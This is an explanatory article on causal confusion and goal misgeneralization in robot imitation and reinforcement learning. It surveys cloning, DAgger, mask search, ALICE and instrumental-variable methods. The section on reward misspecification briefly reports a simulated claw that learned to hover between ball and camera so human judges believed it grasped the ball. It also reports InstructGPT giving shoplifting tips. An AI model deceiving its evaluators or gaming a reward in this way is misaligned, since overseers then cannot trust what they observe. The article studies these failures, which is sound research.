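# Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization in robot imitation and reinforcement learning

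## How a robot can succeed in training for the wrong reason

Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization are failures of robots and software agents that learn a task from demonstrations or rewards. Such an agent learns a policy, a function that turns what it observes (camera images, joint angles, sometimes a written instruction) into its next action. In training, some feature of the surroundings accompanies the right behaviour, and the policy comes to depend on that feature instead of on the task itself. The robot performs well until the feature no longer accompanies the right behaviour, and then it does the wrong thing, often skilfully.

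### How policies learn

The simplest way to teach a robot is behavioural cloning. An expert, usually a person at a remote control or a steering wheel, performs the task many times while a computer records each observation with the action the expert took. Engineers then fit a model, typically a neural network, to predict the action from the observation, much as they would fit one to label photographs. When the robot works alone, it carries out the action the model predicts. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine trace the method back to 1964.

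Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a reward, a number that scores what happens according to a rule the designer wrote. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward indicates that an attempt went well, but not which feature of the situation made it go well.

Cloning can also fail because its training examples come from states the expert visited, while a robot working alone affects what it observes next by how it moves. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and is likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a clone that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If ε is 0.001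 and a run lasts 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes per run. A policy with the same error rate on the states it reaches itself would average one mistake in ten runs.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds. Engineers run the current policy, record the states it reaches, ask the expert for the right action in each, add the answers to the earlier data, and retrain on all of it. The expert must therefore stay available throughout training. The dataset gradually fills with situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with few further mistakes, and that some policy can fit the accumulated data well.

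DAgger can also correct a policy that depends on the wrong feature. The learner's errors may lead it into states where that feature no longer predicts the right action, and the expert's labels for those states then show which feature matters. This works only for features that the robot's actions can change. For example, it can't correct a policy that relies on the colour of a wall if the wall was the same colour in every demonstration and stays that colour whatever the robot does.

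### When two rules fit the same data

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by visual demonstration, describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee. In every demonstration the cup stands next to a bowl, though the person cares only about the cup. The robot could learn to find the cup, or to find the bowl and reach a little to one side, and either rule would grasp the cup in every demonstrated setup.

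*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating an observation x as generated by two sets of factors: u, the task-relevant factors that determine the right action y, and v, everything else in view. The right action depends on u alone, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A policy has learned a shortcut when its action still changes with v. Shortcuts can arise when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) differs from p(u)p(v). In the kitchen example, u is the position of the cup and v the position of the bowl. The two can be dependent even if each varies widely. The bowl can be anywhere on the table and its position will still predict the cup's, as long as the cup is always placed with it.

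Many different rules can fit the same demonstrations. Suppose that in every demonstration the cup is at position c and the bowl is 10 cm to its right, at b = c + 10. If the robot aims its hand at w₁c + w₂(b − 10), any pair of weights that adds up to 1 sends the hand exactly to the cup. But if the bowl is then moved 40 cm further right and the cup stays where it is, the hand misses by 40 × w₂ cm. That is 0 cm if the policy uses only the cup, 20 cm if it weights both equally, and 40 cm if it uses only the bowl. *CIVIL* makes the same point with linear regression, stating that any non-zero correlation between inputs leaves infinitely many solutions. That is too strong, because one input has to be an exact function of the others. With a looser correlation there is a single best solution, but the few examples that favour it may have little effect on training.

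More demonstrations from the same kitchen do not help. Testing on held-back data, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help either, because the held-back mornings also have the bowl beside the cup. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights. Held-out scores stayed the same, but scores on tests for particular weaknesses varied from one copy to the next.

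Accident only partly explains this, because networks also learn some patterns more readily than others. Xing and colleagues note that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and suggest that a policy will favour v when v differs more sharply across the data than u does. They give this as the reason robot policies often follow a scene's appearance rather than the instruction. For reinforcement learning, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or when the agent makes progress towards it more often.

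An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain evidence against it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. Only apples had earned reward in training, but preferring shields was good enough for 25 steps. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which continued after the last monster was gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

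A misleading cue is harder to catch when it improves the score on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the photograph, so the best-scoring model had to use it. In such a case, validation selects the wrong model. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong, where displaying the expert's previous action on the screen lowered the clone's held-out error but also its score in play.

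### Seeing the bowl and moving the bowl

The cup and the bowl are near each other because whoever sets the table puts them down together. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. It makes the bowl a good predictor of where the expert will reach, even though the bowl doesn't influence the reach.

Two similar-sounding questions about the bowl have different answers. Suppose the cup is always with its bowl, on the left half the time and on the right the other half.

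- Among the recorded mornings when the bowl was on the left, how often did the expert reach left? Always. This is p(reach left | bowl left), the probability given an observation.
- If somebody picked up the bowl and put it on the left, wherever the cup happened to be, how often would the expert reach left? Half the time. This is p(reach left | do(bowl left)), the probability given an intervention.

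If someone puts the bowl on the right by hand, the expert still reaches left half the time, so the bowl's position doesn't affect the reach. But the expert reaches left whenever the cup is put on the left, so the cup is the cause.

The calculation follows a general recipe from *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022). We first write the probability of the whole scene as a chain of causes: how the person lays the table, where the cup and the bowl each go given that, and where the expert reaches given the cup. To intervene on the bowl, we delete the link that normally determines its position, set the position by hand and leave every other link as it was.

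Behavioural cloning estimates the observational quantity because recordings contain observational data. De Haan and colleagues argue that a robot working alone needs the interventional one. They model any change in the states a policy encounters as an intervention on those states and prove, under mild assumptions, that predicting the expert's action correctly after such a change requires the right causal structure. Robots also face a confounder that photograph classifiers do not. The previous state and action affect the whole current observation, which can therefore contain traces of what the expert just did. When the policy takes over, those traces come from its own actions, and their link with good behaviour changes.

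### Causal confusion, goal misgeneralization and their neighbours

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning. De Haan and colleagues, who also call it "causal misidentification", defined it as the failure of cloned policies that misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. For example, a cloned driver might brake only if the dashboard brake light is already on. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the term more loosely, to any reliance on spurious correlations that stops a policy from coping with new environments. Xing and colleagues use "shortcut learning" for much the same thing.

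The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues use it for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, such as a game character that runs expertly to the end of a level and ignores the coin it was trained to collect. Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system. Under their definition, a system pursues the wrong goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well, whether or not it internally represents or desires that goal. They also require that the system could have done the intended task in the new setting, with at most some quick retuning.

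Causal confusion is a wrong reason for acting, while goal misgeneralization is a kind of outcome, and either can occur without the other. The kitchen robot that splits its weights between cup and bowl is causally confused, but it closes its hand on empty air, which serves no goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees, which regrow faster when more of them are left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the entire map. They count this as goal misgeneralization, though it is hard to find a misleading cue in it.

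Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization coincide when a robot relies on a misleading cue to choose its goal. Suppose a household asks its robot for a cup every morning and a plate every evening, and the robot learns to choose by the light in the window. When somebody asks for a cup at dusk, the robot skilfully brings a plate. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) states that earlier work had studied causal confusion as a cause of complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour, but that it can also lead an agent to optimise the wrong goal.

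Capability failure is the more familiar problem of a robot that stops doing anything sensible. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, largely by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering round every obstacle, and kept collecting penalties even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random because it was so good at following the partner.

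The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a robot that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving this model should reduce capability failures, but if the robot's learned measure of success is biased, the improvement also helps the robot pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

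In reward misspecification, the reward itself is wrong. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by checking the policy's score under the original reward. A policy that exploits a badly written reward scores highly on it, while a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

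The test works only if one knows what the reward was. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store. If its human raters had rarely seen such questions, the model may have learned to be helpful and wrongly extended this to harmful requests. If they had seen them and preferred the helpful answer, the feedback itself was wrong. The raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, but Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur at once.

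### Why the ordinary checks pass

The coffee robot would do well on every routine measurement. Its training loss (the prediction error on the demonstrations) would be low because the bowl rule fits the demonstrations. Its validation loss (the same error on held-back recordings) would be low because the rule fits those too. If engineers then had the robot make coffee twenty times in the kitchen where they trained it, it would make twenty good cups.

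Recent systems give no more reason to trust such scores. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy built on a pretrained model of images and text). When asked for a can of alphabet soup, the policy succeeded in 100% of trials with the can where it had been in training, but in none with the can at any of the three positions farthest from there.

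Watching the robot's movements does not help much either. The arm slows as it should and the fingers close at the right moment, because the robot has learned the motor skill. An observer looking for jerks and collisions will find none. The observer can detect the fault only by comparing what the robot did with what it was supposed to do, in a scene where the two can differ.

To produce such a scene, a tester changes v while holding u fixed, for instance by sliding the bowl away from the cup. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contrastive evaluations" for checks that alter one thing about an input and see whether the output changes when it should not. Choosing what to alter is difficult because many things besides the bowl, such as the tablecloth, the window, the camera bracket or the time of day, may have stayed constant or varied with the task throughout training. Shah and colleagues regard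 anticipating all the relevant variation before deployment as the core difficulty. This applies to tests as much as to training data, since testers won't think to move the bowl unless they suspect the robot relies on it.

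## A cloned driver that brakes only when the brake light is on

De Haan and colleagues introduced causal confusion with a thought experiment about driving. Engineers train two networks of the same kind to imitate an expert driver, using the same recordings. The first network receives the camera's whole view, which includes the windshield and a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. For the second, the engineers cover the dashboard. Both predict the expert's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake only when the lamp is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

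A rule that brakes whenever the brake light is on can match the expert in nearly every recorded frame. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the expert makes 10 stops of 20 frames each, braking exactly when a pedestrian is in the road. Suppose also that the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule is then wrong on the first frame of each stop, when the expert brakes but the light is still off, and on the first frame after each stop, when the expert has released the pedal but the light is still on. With these 20 errors, the rule matches the expert in 980 frames, or 98%. A rule that never brakes would match in 80% of frames.

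When the rule drives the car, its own actions control the lamp. The car sets off with the lamp off, so the rule does not brake, and the lamp stays off for the whole drive. The car never brakes, even for a pedestrian. On the same route, it would fail to brake in all 200 frames in which the expert braked. A policy that based its decisions on the road but chose wrongly in a random 3% of frames would score 97% on the recording, slightly worse than the lamp rule, but would nearly always brake for a pedestrian within a frame or two.

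### Adding the previous action to five simulated tasks

To test whether real networks behave this way, de Haan and colleagues took five tasks that cloning can normally learn and added a signal equivalent to the brake light. Two are control problems: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The others are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded it. In the "confounded" version, the observation also included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a small digit in the corner of the screen in the games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number and the game screens were unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

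All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. In the original version, their scores rose towards the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, they either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never did. The effect was clearest in Pong, where the confounded clones had a lower validation loss but earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues regard this pattern, in which more information makes a policy perform worse once the situation shifts, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion. They cite the same pattern in more realistic driving, where networks given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse.

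Statistics alone would not identify the useless input in the confounded MountainCar data. Causal discovery algorithms check which variables still predict one another once others are known. Here, an input would count as a cause of the expert's action if it still carried information about that action once the previous state and action were known. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.654. Once de Haan and colleagues took the previous state and action as known, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the algorithm would conclude that none of the three is a cause. The game's physics are deterministic, so the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, which then adds no information about the expert's action. Much of what a robot observes is deterministic in the same way, and de Haan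 and colleagues concluded that the learner has to experiment.

### One network for every subset of inputs

Their remedy starts with a list of the policy's n inputs. Any explanation of the expert's behaviour amounts to a choice of which inputs matter, and we can write that choice as a mask G, a row of n ones and zeros. There are 2ⁿ possible masks. Instead of training a separate network for each, de Haan and colleagues train one:

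π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so an entry of 0 hides that input. The network also receives the mask, because otherwise it could not distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is really 0. Training draws masks at random, with every mask equally likely, and minimises the average error in predicting the expert's action.

For a car with two inputs, pedestrian and lamp, the network then contains four drivers: one that uses both inputs, one that uses only the pedestrian, one that uses only the lamp, and one that uses neither. It is hard to tell from the recordings which driver is best, because the lamp-only driver already matches them 98% of the time.

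If the task has a reward, the learner can find the right mask by trial. It draws a mask, drives a whole episode with it, records the total reward and repeats. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion masks. To avoid trying them all, de Haan and colleagues use a linear energy model, which assumes that each input adds a fixed amount to the total reward regardless of which others are present. The predicted reward for mask G is w·G + b, with one weight per input, and linear regression estimates the weights from the episodes so far. The learner draws the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), so it includes inputs with high weights more often. At the end it keeps the inputs whose weights are positive.

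Suppose an episode scores 1 if the car stops for pedestrians and 0 otherwise. The pedestrian-only driver scores 1. The driver with both inputs relies on the lamp and scores 0. The lamp-only driver and the driver with neither input also score 0. Regression on these four results gives the pedestrian a weight of +0.5 and the lamp a weight of −0.5, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the lamp. The search succeeds even though the assumption behind it is false here, since seeing the pedestrian helps only when the lamp is hidden. It may fail in tasks where the inputs interact in more complicated ways.

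If an expert is available, the learner can ask questions instead. It drives with random masks, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most. It then scores each mask by how well its policy agrees with the expert's answers. A frame with a pedestrian ahead and the lamp off would be worth asking about, because the pedestrian-only driver brakes and the lamp-only driver does not. On a clear road with the lamp off, all the policies agree, so the expert's answer would not help choose between masks. This method should need fewer answers than DAgger, because the answers are used only to choose a mask, while DAgger uses them to train the policy itself.

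Images need one more step, because a single pixel may show the ball at one moment and something irrelevant at another. De Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the frame. A training penalty encourages the network to use a separate number for each feature of the scene. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, and applied the masks to those numbers.

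### How far the search closed the gap

On MountainCar and Hopper, searching by trial recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action.

On Hopper they also tried GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which lets a policy practise in the environment and rewards it for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the mask search, but it learned equally well whether or not the policy's input included the previous action, even though it involves no causal reasoning. A policy that follows a rule like braking only when the brake light is on soon behaves unlike the expert when it practises, and GAIL penalises it for that.

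In Pong and UpNDown, the mask search performed as well as a clone that received the original screen through the same β-VAE. It also improved performance in Enduro, but not to that level. The β-VAE's compression lowered reward somewhat in all three games. Dropout, the remedy from the driving system ChauffeurNet, helped only in UpNDown. To see what the search had discarded in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the rejected numbers with random values and redrew the frames. The digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

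Querying the expert worked on the two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and outperformed DAgger at the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert doesn't track reward closely enough.

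The method also depends on having inputs that each describe one thing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues took the three numbers that describe MountainCar (two for the car's state, one for the previous action) and applied a fixed random rotation, so that each new number mixed all three. No mask can then remove the previous action alone. MountainCar subtracts one point per time step, so scores closer to zero are better. After 30 trial episodes, the search scored −137 with separate inputs and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 expert queries, the scores were −140 and −165. De Haan and colleagues conclude that separation matters. The expert-query result supports this conclusion better than the trial result, where the gap is only eight time steps and they give no measure of spread.

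"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" acknowledges that its remedy was validated only in synthetic settings, simpler than the driving problems that motivated it. The paper recommends searching by trial when it would be too dangerous to put a human driver into the situations a half-trained policy gets into. But trials in a real car would also be dangerous, because they include letting the policy that brakes only when the brake light is on drive. The search therefore needs a simulator or a task where crashes do little harm.

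### Feedback or causation?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these clones fail but reject the causal explanation. They attribute the failure to feedback, in which a policy's actions affect its later inputs. For example, a cloned driver that brakes by mistake then observes that it has just braked, and keeps braking. They view causal confusion as a conspicuous case of a familiar problem, in which the policy drifts away from the states the expert visited.

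Their technical objection is that the policy can observe the supposed confounder, the previous state and action. When the policy observes everything that matters, the expert action for a given observation is the same whether it is set by hand or just seen, so there is no confounding in the formal sense. Cloning will then recover the expert's rule if there is enough data covering every combination of inputs and the network can represent the rule.

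The lamp example supports both sides, because their claims concern different quantities. The expert brakes in 190 of the 200 frames in which the lamp is on, so p(brake | lamp on) is 95%. If somebody wired the lamp to stay on, the expert would still brake only for pedestrians, in 20% of frames. Seeing the lamp on and setting it on therefore give different braking probabilities when the lamp is considered alone, as de Haan and colleagues hold. But the expert brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the road, however the lamp came to be on or off, so seeing and setting agree when the observation includes both the lamp and the road, as Spencer and colleagues hold. The pedestrian rule fits all 1,000 frames and the lamp rule fits 980. The difficulty is that a network can do very well without learning from the 20 frames that separate them.

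Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by what it takes to fix them:

- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly, and more data is enough.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime it cannot, but the expert visited every state the learner will reach, if only rarely. The existing recordings then suffice, together with a simulator.
- In the hard regime it cannot, and the expert never visited some of those states. Someone has to ask the expert about them, as DAgger does.

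For the middle regime they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. The simplest version runs the current policy in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then gives more weight to recorded frames from those states. Frames with a pedestrian in the road and the lamp off make up 1% of our recording, but 20% of the frames the lamp rule encounters when it drives, so each of those 10 recorded frames gets a weight of 20. Frames with the lamp on get no weight, because the lamp never comes on when the lamp rule drives. On the reweighted recording, the lamp rule's accuracy drops from 98% to 80%, while the pedestrian rule still scores 100%. This requires no new answers from the expert. If the lamp came on in the same frame in which the expert braked, no recorded frame would show a pedestrian with the lamp off, and there would be nothing to reweight.

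Spencer and colleagues' experiments support their diagnosis more than their remedy, ALICE. With 25 expert demonstrations on MountainCar, an ordinary clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the expert. The extra input therefore did no harm on a task where de Haan and colleagues had found a large gap. Spencer and colleagues attribute the different result to stronger optimisation and different networks. But on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, with a wide spread between runs. For Hopper they report only the clone without the previous action, and they did not test the Atari games. Plain cloning came so close to the expert on most of these benchmarks that ALICE had little room to improve on it.

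They grant that de Haan and colleagues would be right if the expert were reacting to something the learner cannot observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies that case. Its smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but it isn't told where the prize is. When it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, which is reasonable. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the records held one, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own arbitrary choice as evidence about the world, as if the expert had made it. The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions,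 which provide evidence about their consequences but not about what came before them.

The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling game with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator pulls an arm and wins nothing, the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other, should fall to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double overall even though the arm paid nothing. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled mostly on a bad arm twice and on the best arm once. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three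 runs.

Ortega and colleagues' argument also applies to the brake light, though they do not discuss it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driver who hears honking that the car's visual sensors cannot detect. If the expert brakes because of a horn, a lit brake light in the recordings is evidence of a horn, and a good predictor should use it. But once the clone is driving, a lit brake light means only that the clone braked a moment ago.

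The accounts therefore imply different results from collecting far more demonstrations and training a larger network. Spencer and colleagues expect the failure to go away if the camera records everything the expert reacts to. If the camera misses some of it, Ortega and colleagues expect the bias to remain regardless of the amount of data or the power of the model. Some of the confounded clones in the 2019 experiments caught up when given more demonstrations, which fits the feedback account. The others could have lacked enough data, a suitable network or a view of something the expert used.

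Both accounts attribute the problem to the policy's own past actions, which it receives as inputs but which don't carry the same information as the past actions in the recordings. Both also recommend asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has brought about, though for different reasons. Spencer and colleagues use the answers as examples from states the expert rarely or never visited. Ortega and colleagues need them even in familiar states, to teach the policy how little its own past actions reveal. They consider learning this from recordings alone an open problem, although they expect the delusion to be negligible when the observations make the hidden fact clear. Neither account requires hiding the previous action from the policy. Spencer and colleagues note that a controller often needs it to move smoothly, so masking it can make the movement less smooth.

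### Choosing where the expert starts

Later work looked for ways to identify misleading inputs without rewards or expert queries. Pfrommer and colleagues rely on the fact that experimenters can nearly always choose how each demonstration begins. They randomize the starting state, let the expert perform the task as usual, and record the result.

Their algorithm examines each observed feature in the first frame. If a feature influences the expert, they assume it reflects some part of the underlying state, such as a position or an angle. That part of the state should be statistically related both to the feature and to what the expert does over the next few steps. If no part of the state passes both tests, the algorithm masks the feature. In the first frame of a drive, the distance to a pedestrian depends on where the experimenters put the car, and so does the expert's braking. The lamp has no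 previous action to display yet, so it is unrelated to the starting state and the algorithm masks it. The test has to use the first frame because variables in later frames are related through their shared history.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely never masks a feature the expert uses, though it may leave in some misleading ones. They assume that the causal structure stays the same over time and that the expert reacts within a known number of steps.

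They tested the method on two simulated systems, each with an artificial stand-in for the brake light. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a coloured square showed the last action. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot encoded the last two motor commands. The masked policy clearly beat plain cloning on both. On CartPole it did nearly as well as a clone for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. On Reacher a gap remained, which they attributed to the β-VAE not fully separating the dot from the rest of the scene. They name the need for cleanly separable features as the method's main limit, and the 2019 remedy shares it.

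### Causes that the recordings leave out

A mask can remove a misleading input but cannot supply a missing one, such as the horn. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier work treated spurious correlations, self-delusions and covariate shift as separate problems. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) try to unify them in one framework, with the brake-light problem as a special case.

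They distinguish facts that the expert knows and the learner does not from disturbances that neither can observe. Their example is airline pricing. Staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset lacks, and fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, then shift the actual price. In symbols, the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

where s_t is the visible state, u_t is what only the expert knows, and ε_t is the disturbance. The disturbance affects the states as well as the actions, so the recent history partly predicts it. A clone that fits the recorded actions therefore learns to reproduce some of the disturbance along with the expert's decisions.

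To separate them, Shao and colleagues borrow a tool from econometrics called an instrumental variable, which is something that predicts the input but has no connection with the disturbance. If disturbances die out after k steps, the history up to k steps ago qualifies. They look for a policy π whose errors average out to zero given that older history:

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

h_t is everything recorded up to time t. The algorithm fits a model that predicts the recent history and the action from the older history. It then trains the policy on that model's predictions instead of the raw recordings, which removes the part of the action that came from the recent disturbance. Because the policy receives the whole history, it can also infer some of the information that only the expert had.

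Shao and colleagues report that this method, using only a fixed set of demonstrations, beats earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, including some with robots. It requires that the disturbances add to the action and that k, or an upper limit for it, is known. The longer the disturbances last, the older the data used as the instrument must be, and the less informative it is about the present. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses these limitations by testing the data for a valid instrument before training the policy.

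*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) presents larger tests in which the hidden conditions change between training and use. In one set, a simulated four-legged "ant" must get through a maze in wind it cannot sense. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, the compass readings correlate with the expert's turns because the wind affects both. In a second set of mazes, a simulated humanoid faces ground tremors that disturb its vibration sensor. The paper compares ordinary methods, which receive the disturbed sensor's readings, with causal versions that leave them out. One of the methods is SQIL, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for the expert's recorded moves but not for its own.

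| Success rate (%) | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Ordinary SQIL | Causal SQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

The ant results are stark, but the large humanoid maze is less informative because even the expert nearly always failed there. The causal versions also received a short window of recent time steps, which may have helped them. But ordinary SQIL did about as well as causal SQIL under the training conditions, so most of its collapse must come from the change in conditions.

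On Hopper, GAIL had coped with the previous action because practice exposed the bad rule. But in the ant mazes, the ordinary version practised in the same winds as the expert, so the compass remained a useful guide throughout training. When the wind changed, GAIL's success rate was zero. Tagor and colleagues conclude that no test under the training conditions can reveal this kind of confounding. Their method avoids it by using a causal diagram of the task, so someone has to know beforehand that the wind disturbs the compass.

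## Cloned cars that stop and do not start again

In the brake-light experiments, the researchers added the misleading input themselves. A cloned car's ordinary inputs can also mislead it, because almost any record of what the car has been doing also predicts what the expert would do next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive from a single camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's current speed. Some of the resulting cars stopped and never started again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

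Suppose an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer saves ten frames per second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the expert does not accelerate, so the rule "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" matches the expert 99.7% of the time. A rule based on the traffic light would match every frame, but it is harder to learn because the network has to find a few coloured pixels in an image, whereas the speed is a single input number. If the clone learns the speed rule and then stops for any reason while driving on its own, it will not accelerate again because its speed is zero.

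The brake light works the same way, and engineers can cover it without losing anything. But Codevilla and colleagues point out that a network that isn't given the car's speed cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

### How often the cars got stuck

Codevilla and colleagues built a benchmark called NoCrash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They recorded more than 400 hours of its driving in one town under four kinds of weather. After removing simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases, they kept 100 hours, and they trained most of their networks on 10 of those. Each test consists of 25 trips through empty streets, regular traffic or dense traffic. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination within the time limit and without a significant collision. Some tests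 take place in a second town, in weather that was not in the training data, or both.

They attributed a failure to inertia when the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. On empty streets in the second town, under new weather, the network trained on 10 hours of data completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. The network trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Timeouts can include slow cars as well as stopped ones, but no traffic was in the way. In the training town, timeouts on empty streets rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%, so testing there would not have revealed the problem. In the second town under familiar weather, they fell from 12.7% to 7.7%.

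On the same empty streets, under the same new weather, the 100-hour network drove through 78% of red lights, compared with 64% for the 10-hour network, so its extra stopping did not come from obeying traffic lights more often. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to the variety of the data growing more slowly than the number of examples of common behaviour. With ten times as much driving, the number of lights turning green and the number of frames spent waiting both grow roughly tenfold.

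Two networks trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds also failed in different ways in dense traffic. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard.

To reduce the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. One part of the network turns the image into a list of 512 numbers. A control branch combines this list with the measured speed to choose the steering, throttle and brake, while a second branch estimates the speed from the list alone. Training adjusts the part that produces the list to reduce errors in both branches, so the list comes to include visual signs of the car's speed, such as open road, bends and the state of the traffic lights. The control branch can then use these signs and depend less on the measured speed.

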